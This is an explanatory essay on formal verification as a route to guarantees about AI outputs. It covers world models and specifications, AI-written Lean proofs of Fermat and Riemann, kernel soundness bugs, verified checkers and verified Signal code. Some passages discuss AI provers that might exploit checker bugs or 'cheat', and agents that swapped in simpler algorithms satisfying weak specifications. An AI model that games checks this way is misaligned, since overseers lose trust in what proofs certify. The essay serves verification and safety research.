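# Scaling formal verification to guarantees about complex AI outputs

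## What the verifier must prove, and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers apply it to chip designs, flight controllers and small critical programs, where testing would leave too many cases unexamined. AI developers rely mainly on tests. They run a system on many inputs, look for bad behaviour and correct what they find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter rule for safety-critical systems, under which developers would have to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system or its output meets a safety requirement. Its model is civil engineering, where better theory has cut the share of bridges that collapse within ten years from about a quarter in the 1870s to below 0.4%.

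Three components produce the guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. The specification defines precisely which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether, or with what probability, the system meets the specification under the world model.

One of the paper's examples is a program that a language model has translated from C into Rust, a newer language whose compiler rules out most of the memory errors that C leaves to the programmer. The specification has two parts: the Rust program must do what the C program did, and it must not contain certain listed kinds of security flaw. The world model consists only of the conditions that inputs will satisfy and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every input those conditions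 allow, whereas a test suite would try a few thousand. If the conditions limit each message to 4,096 bytes and somebody sends 5,000, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover that message.

A self-driving car needs a far richer world model, because its specification concerns what happens on the road and not just what the software outputs. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, sketches how this could work in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with the paper's co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber. A neural network reads the cameras and proposes to accelerate and turn the wheel. The verifier runs the proposal through a simplified physics of moving objects for a few time steps, and the car acts on it only if everything stays within the specified limits. Otherwise the car slows down or pulls over. Ammann describes the three components together as a gate that every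 output must pass before it can affect the world.

### The definition in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version in an appendix. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of world states and O the set of observations. For any set X, let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) the set of all subsets of X.

- A policy π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) takes the whole sequence of past observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
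- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
- A specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, where Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models.
- A verifier V_ψ : Π × M → P([0, 1]) computes or estimates that number and returns a set of possible values, for example an interval.

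A tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ is a guaranteed safe AI system if V_ψ(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For example, if ψ is the probability that a car completes its trip without hitting anyone, the permissible set might be all probabilities above 0.99999.

The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than one, because some uncertainties can't be assigned probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the model includes three possible behaviours, under which the chance of a collision is zero, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If nobody can say how likely each behaviour is, these chances can't be averaged, so the verifier has to check all three and use the highest, 1 in 1,000. Computer scientists call this kind of uncertainty nondeterminism, and much of the later argument depends on it.

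Nothing in the tuple requires m to represent the actual environment. Dalrymple and colleagues include that requirement in the informal version of their definition, which says the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

### From tests to proofs

Verifiers differ in what they can establish, and the paper ranks them on a scale from 0 to 10.

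| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Tests the system ad hoc |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that auditors can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to widen the coverage |
| 4 | Fuzzes the system from outside: an automated tool picks each new input in the light of earlier responses |
| 5 | Fuzzes with a view of the system's internal states |
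| 6 | Samples in such a way that, given infinite time, it would cover every possible input |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, and searches first where failure looks likeliest |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much of the state space is still uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Establishes a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

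Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees because of what can be concluded once the verifier finishes. A test shows that the system worked on the cases tried, and extending that result to other cases requires assuming that they resemble the old ones. The paper's example is a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. This inference is weaker than it sounds, since a car with exactly that failure rate would drive a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The inference also no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

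Levels 6 and 7 guarantee full coverage in the limit, but give no figure for coverage at any finite time. The paper's definition is looser than its scale on this point, since it accepts asymptotic guarantees. Level 8 gives a figure, such as 2% of the state space left to search after an hour. This is useful against accidents but less so against an attacker, who may target the remaining 2%.

At level 9 the bound is sound, meaning that the true probability of failure is never higher than the stated one. A proof that failure is impossible under the world model is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 adds human readability, but for outright proofs Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough. A proof can be written as a proof certificate, a complete record of the argument that a program can check step by step. This program, the trusted checker, can be a few hundred lines of human-written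 code. People then need to understand only the checker, and an untrusted AI can search for the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean already work this way, and the paper sketches how to train an AI to find the proofs.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the hardware, the specification and the world model.

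### One output at a time, for a limited period

The framework lets a verifier examine the policy before deployment or each output before use. A proof about the policy must cover every history the system could encounter, which is hardest when the policy is a large neural network. Checking one output is a smaller task. The verifier can approve the Rust translation by examining the two programs, without understanding the model that wrote the translation.

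This reduction in work has limits. When the output is a program, it will run many times, so its proof must still cover every permitted input. A series of individually harmless actions can also lead to a state with no safe way out. For example, a car that checks for collisions only half a second ahead may pass every check until it is too close to a wall to brake in time. Designers of control systems therefore verify recoverability, which means that after the proposed action, a simple backup controller could still bring the car to a safe stop.

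Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again. If it doesn't, it must shut down or switch to a safe mode. Short periods make the proof easier because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time. With ten possible developments at each step, there are 100,000 paths over five steps and 10⁵⁰ over fifty. Verifiers group paths instead of listing them, but over long periods the groups tend to become coarse and the bounds loose.

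A short period also gives the world model less time to go wrong. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification over n steps under the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then, as the paper notes, the policy will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this comes to about 0.905, so even a perfect proof guarantees only about 90% when the underlying model is right 99.99% of the time per step. Reaching 99.9% over the same 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. A controller that makes ten decisions a second gets through 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. Over an hour, the guarantee is at most 96.5% with an ε of one in a million, and less than 3% with ε = 0.0001. The actual probability of avoiding harm can be higher, since a model error doesn't always cause harm.

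Cutting the hour into 36 periods of 100 seconds leaves the product unchanged. The gain is that between periods, operators can compare the model's forecasts with the sensor readings, correct the model, or stop.

No proof supplies the value of ε. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows this in small puzzle environments, where a system learns the rules by interaction and writes them in Lean. Lean guarantees whatever follows from the rules, but only more interaction can test whether the rules fit the environment. An estimate of ε from past data is also least reliable when an AI searches for actions the verifier will pass, because the AI is then in effect searching for places where the world model is wrong.

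*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm when nobody knows which world model is right. The method starts with a countable list of candidate models, called theories, gives each a prior probability, and updates these on the data by Bayes's rule. Averaging the theories' forecasts of harm would be unsafe, because the correct theory may be outweighed by the others. The verifier instead goes down the list from the most to the least probable theory, keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the probability accumulated so far, and takes the highest forecast of harm among those it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds that forecast, even when the data are not independent draws. The result assumes that the true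 theory was on the list with a non-zero prior, and that someone can compute the probabilities exactly. The method can be very cautious. If the true theory's prior was one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million, so even very implausible theories can block an action. In a simulation of a gambling machine with ten levers that explodes when a reward is too high, the verifier refused almost every action when α was near zero.

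A later version of this programme has the same dependence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under assumptions about training, the result is unlikely to be a dangerous predictor. They measure danger by what the available evidence supports, not by the unknown truth, so their bound does not cover a hazard for which the data contain no evidence.

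### Can a world model support a proof about the world?

Critics of the framework doubt that anyone can build sound world models for the dangers that matter most. They point out that proofs are about symbols, and that formal verification has succeeded on problems that are largely symbolic. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out internal faults in the landing software. Their proof did not cover the descent or the possibility of a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

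Biology is much harder. One of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one exceptionally simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. People pose a different kind of difficulty, because the harm a chatbot's answer does depends on who reads it and what they do next. Even software becomes hard to verify once it goes online. Proving that a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database server would require a model of every server it might contact.

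Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells, and that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a generally intelligent machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda and calls them challenging to construct.

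Advocates' main reply is that a world model can be sound without being precise. A nondeterministic model can cover what a person might do without predicting what they will do. Ammann likewise says in the interview that the aim is to handle uncertainty well and accept some excess caution. For viruses, advocates propose checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies. It answers the demand for whole-body simulation, but it requires a sound model of how proteins bind and covers only harm that begins with a virus entering a cell. The reply is weaker for human behaviour. A model that permits everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer will permit something terrible, so the verifier will reject nearly every answer.

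Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a good reason to write world models down, but it does not show that proofs based on them will be strong. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, its world must be predictable enough to model. But the verifier has to rule out every dangerous plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct it along the way.

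Another approach is to choose systems whose properties are easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal by co-authors Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build infrastructure from simple components, each with its own proof: a login that nobody can pass without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list does not need to test whether each one is dangerous. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a theorem that supports this kind of design. If a language model's possible outputs include every finite string, no program can block every output a policy forbids and let through every output it allows, unless an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A finite approved list meets this condition because an algorithm can check whether a sequence is on it. Biologists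 must still determine whether the listed sequences are harmless, and the list excludes useful sequences that nobody has yet examined.

Advocates also expect AI to write the world models. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate alternatives, because the comparison penalises a formal model that divides the same situation more finely than the reference does. The test also ran with the language models' reasoning switched off. Still, these were games with known rules, and a check for consistency missed nearly all the differences. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argues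 that even predictive accuracy does not establish safety on its own, since errors can also enter through observation, planning or execution.

The remaining option is to stay within limited domains. In the interview, Goldhaber describes guarantees for a narrow area such as power infrastructure, and Ammann adds a more conservative backup system that takes over when observations depart from the model. This is the most credible form of the proposal, but it gives up much of the original motivation, which was general AI acting in open environments. The backup also helps only if the first sign of error comes before the harm, and switching to it after a pathogen has been released would be too late.

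Advocates have not yet produced a model of human behaviour that is sound and still tight enough for a useful assistant to pass verification. Critics mostly object to exact prediction, but the framework needs only a bound, and they have not shown that useful bounds are unattainable for a power grid or a warehouse robot. Their objection is weakest for the translated C program, provided its specification covers only the program's own behaviour, because its world model can be a page of conditions on the inputs.

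## AI-written proofs and the programs that check them

Verifying a mathematical theorem requires no world model, because a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem holds in any environment. Mathematics therefore shows what a verifier can do when the other difficulties are absent. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs millions of lines long, far too long for anyone to read.

Most of these proofs are in Lean, which runs the source code, including search programs called tactics, to produce a proof term in which every step is explicit. Lean's kernel checks only this term, not the source code. For example, the square of every even number is even. The proof term for this claim is a function that takes a number n, a number k and a proof that n = 2k, and returns the number 2k² with a proof that n² = 2 · 2k². The kernel confirms that the function returns such a number and proof for every permitted input.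 This check is the same even if a language model tried ten thousand wrong arguments before finding the proof.

### Training an AI to find proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to train such a prover, based on a 2020 proposal by their co-author Christian Szegedy. Language models extract definitions and statements from the mathematics and computer science literature and translate them into a formal language. Another model learns to write proofs from existing formal theorems. The translators and the prover then train together. The prover tries to prove each translated statement, the proof assistant accepts or rejects the attempt, and successful proofs become training data for the prover.

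The translator learns from the successes too, but a proof alone doesn't show that a translation is right. If "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is mistranslated as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers", the prover will succeed at once. Under the plan, a translation therefore counts as correct only if it also helps to prove other statements, as the informal original does.

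AI developers have since carried out large parts of this plan. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, lists gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for Harmonic and ByteDance among Lean's milestones of July 2025. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that by November 2026 any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model could formalise their own papers. Nobody has yet formalised the whole literature. Training on Lean is attractive because the kernel supplies a reward without human judgement, but it also rewards any trick that gets past the kernel.

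In their 2024 plan, Dalrymple and colleagues expected the AI prover to be fairly harmless because it would know only mathematics and computer science and would interact only with a theorem prover. The companies now use general-purpose models instead. These models may know how proof checkers have failed in the past, and they can write code that attacks one, so more depends on the checker than the plan assumed.

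### From Fermat to Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Two months into the review of an earlier version, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise the proof, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents finished formalising the proof in 11 days in August 2026.

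The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked informally that it was true as written, and caught several false ones.

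Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof with 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code, of which some 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib. People occasionally set priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

A 13-million-line proof can be easier to trust than a 129-page one because people need to read only the final theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. They don't have to review the 29,511 intermediate statements. If one of these is false, a sound kernel will not accept a proof of it, and if one is weaker than intended, the step that relies on it will fail.

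OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, though this code did not always prove the paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

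A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, followed five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks. At fifty lines a page, the shorter one would still fill about 1,500 pages, so it is some way below the top level of the verifier scale, where people can read the proof themselves.

### How the Lean community certified the Riemann proof

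The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on four criteria that the Xena post had set out the week before.

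The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This was easy to ensure here because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had examined. The definition is a few lines long, and it predates the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

The code must also compile. Alpöge's library has 175,187 modules, and dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling at this scale requires a powerful computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Compiling also carries a risk, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and these could in principle delete files, so Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof inside a sandbox, an isolated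 environment.

The third criterion is that the code proves that exact statement. Lean lets programmers redefine its syntax, so a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis could mean something else. A tool called comparator checks for this, using a separate, trusted file in which someone has written the intended statement. According to Lean's reference manual, comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it then replays the proof in the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the trusted file. The manual recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, and Lean's developers include all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

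Finally, the proof must be valid. Sutherland (2026) published the export, a file of about 61.6 GB, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and ran several checkers on the proof within hours of its release. The checkers included nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust; lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean that closely follows the official one; and con-leche, a newer kernel that comes with a proof of its own soundness.

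| Checker | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computation steps |
| nanoda, full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean's kernel, full export | Still running, on a single thread |
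| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | Declined, because they did not support one type definition in the proof |

A sound checker must never accept a false theorem, but it may fail to accept a true one, so the last row is not evidence against the proof. By the next day, con-ron and Lean's official kernel were among the checkers that had accepted the export.

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that simply declares its conclusion as a new axiom. He ran the tests with Claude Code, so a system related to the one that helped write the proof also helped check it. This matters little, because he published the files with their digital fingerprints, and anyone with a computer that has about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche run.

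### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The fourth criterion is only as reliable as the checkers. Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind a checker of a few hundred lines, but Lean's kernel is much larger. *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts that when developers rewrote most of Lean for version 4, they kept the old kernel but added features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

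On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in proof checkers, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have made the kernel accept any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

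De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Each omitted a different check, and the false proof exploited both omissions. The nanoda bug was already public, and its developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. The release notes for Lean (2026) acknowledged that Comparator gave no protection by itself because it relied on the same kernel. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied the kernel's treatment of the relevant definitions.

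De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep both programs up to date, since the deception required two distinct bugs. That is fair, but the protection is weaker than it may look. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand at random, both would accept about one in a million. But an AI that searches for flaws does not pick proofs at random, and it needs only one false proof that exploits flaws in both checkers.

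Researchers using AI soon found more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with a cybersecurity model, and nanoda caught every bug he found in this first round. In August he reported three more ways to derive a contradiction, which Lean's developers (2026) fixed in version 4.34.0. Nanoda caught the known exploits of one but accepted a false proof based on another. The third was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, so it could not affect checkers built without that runtime. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check strangers' proofs but not those who write their own.

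Specialists disagree about whether an AI would use such a bug without being asked. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen it happen by December 2026. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects this to happen because training by trial and error tends to produce models that cheat. Thomas also expects cheating, but thinks experts will spot it sooner because the exported proof is inert data, which they can examine in many ways without running any of the attacker's code. The Collatz proof supports Thomas's view, since Lean reports an error when the proof's faulty definition is written out as ordinary source code.

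### Is Lean's kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, who originally developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the trouble lies in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he points out that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and that the Collatz bug reportedly came from these rules. Systems such as HOL Light construct such data types outside the kernel from a few logical principles. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction.

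Paulson also doubts the value of stored proofs and separate checkers. In the systems he prefers, the programming language allows only the kernel's own functions to create theorems, so the system doesn't need to record each proof. He saw stored proofs as a burdensome backup that can fail too, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

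Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size is persuasive, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic that checkers must implement. Breitner defends the theory behind the data types and says the risk lies in their intricate bookkeeping, but that intricacy is a good reason to keep them out of a kernel. The case against independent checkers is now less convincing. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug from Selsam's first search. The bugs came from deliberate tests, not from false theorems that someone had believed, but an untrusted AI writing a proof might also attack the checker deliberately. Stored proofs also let people run the check in a separate process, where the code that produced the proof cannot interfere.

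### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers, and a public test site now compares 36 of them. More implementations make a shared flaw less likely but not impossible. The more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker is sound. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but his proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

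*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead relies on one proof about the program that covers every future run. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

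The proof works by interpreting Lean in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes a member of its type's set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction, which would have to be a member of the empty set. This rules out both programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and flaws in Lean's logic. It does not slow the checker, which checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

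De Moura (2026) describes several remaining assumptions in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The set theory must be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other checkers can re-examine that proof, which makes this much less likely.

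The compiler and runtime are a more practical concern, because con-leche is written in Lean and the August bug hunt had found a fault in Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to occur in both languages for both checkers to accept an invalid proof. Both checkers still rely on the same proof about the algorithm, and con-ron adds Aeneas to the trusted base.

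Size is the other obstacle. Some Lean projects are larger than the Fermat and Riemann proofs. The code for one theorem, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, exceeds 50 million lines, and there are proposals for libraries of more than a billion. External checking currently means exporting a whole development and then rechecking it, and de Moura warns that this does not scale that far. If the Riemann figures grew in proportion to code size, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes, and con-leche would need roughly 3 terabytes of memory and a little over three hours on 64 threads to check it. That running time is tolerable once but not after every small change. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, is working on a compact binary format and on external checkers that examine only what has changed. Such a checker would need a reliable record of which earlier results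 are still valid, and that record would become part of the trusted base.

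## Proofs about AI-written software, and whether they state what was meant

The programs that check mathematical proofs can also check proofs about software, because a program has a precisely defined meaning. Full proofs are therefore more practical for software than for any other complex AI output. The new difficulty is stating what to prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but almost every new program needs a new specification.

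Such a specification usually consists of a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. A program C meets precondition P and postcondition Q if

for every input x: if P(x) holds, then C halts on x and Q(x, C(x)) holds.

Binary search, for example, finds an entry in a list by repeatedly halving the range in which it could be. This works only if the list is sorted, so that is its precondition. In a fully verified system, any code that calls the search must come with a proof that the list it passes is sorted.

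### A sorting routine that returns an empty list

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a routine that sorts whole numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than a number after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be in the wrong order. The verifier is working correctly when it accepts this program.

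Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since the program could return a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, the program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, in which each number occurs exactly as often as before, fixes this. Only one rearrangement is in order, so the specification now fully determines the output, but it still doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every possible order would meet the specification, yet with 30 numbers it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

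Insertion sort illustrates how a proof works. The program takes the numbers one at a time and moves each to the left until it is in place. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds after every round: after k rounds, the first k numbers are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input. This is trivially true at the start, when k is 0. Each round preserves it, because swapping neighbours never adds or removes a number, and the moving number stops once its left neighbour is no larger. After n rounds, a list of any length n therefore satisfies the postcondition.

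In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes the invariant and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. Lean usually requires the programmer to write more of the proof. AI systems can now write both invariants and proofs.

### How well AI writes verified code

Verifying software used to take far more work than writing it. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the effort behind seL4, the verified core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

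The call also cites the vericoding benchmark of 2025, which contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 27% in Lean. The gap is probably due in part to the automatic solvers that help complete proofs in Dafny and Verus. Two other 2025 benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, also require the model to write the specification, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) shows.

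By June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) had verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7%. This task is easier than vericoding because the benchmark supplies the program and its specification, and the AI adds only the missing parts of the proof.

Real software consists of many files that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real code repositories, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In August the best agent completed 27 of the 43 repositories, but it proved no specifications on the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed a shared set of lemmas. They also sometimes replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The benchmark's rules allow this, but a user might have wanted the difficult algorithm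 for its speed.

One specification in Vero requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero, but a program that also emptied every other account would satisfy it. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote several interacting specifications for each function.

### Signal's encryption

In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a public challenge to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. More than 100 million people rely on Signal, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean* models the handshake that opens a Signal chat, and an undated version lists the main security theorem as incomplete.

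A separate team at Google published proofs for much of the protocol in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. The news site anoni.net reported in 2026 that five people completed the work in four weeks and wrote none of the proof by hand.

The theorems apply to the opening handshake and the mechanism that changes the key for every message. They assume an attacker who controls the network and the servers and can steal keys. If a key leaks, earlier messages stay unreadable, and later ones become safe again unless the attacker interferes at the next key update. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

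People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, of which 18,000 are specifications and definitions and 8,000 describe what the processor's instructions do. By comparison, stating the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines on top of Mathlib. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes Google DeepMind's account that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents also chose 1% of the codebase for a person to review again, so that part of the review depended on the agents' judgement.

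EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the whole library. They exclude group chats and key generation, and they assume that the underlying cryptographic functions work as specified. The machine-code theorems require each person to use a single device, so they don't cover someone who reads messages on a phone and a laptop. The handshake's secrecy against quantum computers holds only in a model that treats the cryptography as perfect. Even so, the proofs achieve far more than the August benchmark would have suggested, though experts reviewed the specifications.

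### Why a checker cannot test the intention

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the developer meant. Someone could write the intention down as a second formal statement and have a program compare the two, but then someone would have to check whether the second statement matches the intention. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it matches what was meant.

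Buzzard's example on Xena is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that someone might write in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but a sound kernel won't accept any proof of it.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If a mistake had restricted n to multiples of 4 and kept the numbers positive, the statement would be true and its proof short, since Fermat proved the case n = 4. The faulty sorting specification is also too weak.

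Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the list's infinite families. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem weaker, and it could still be proved.

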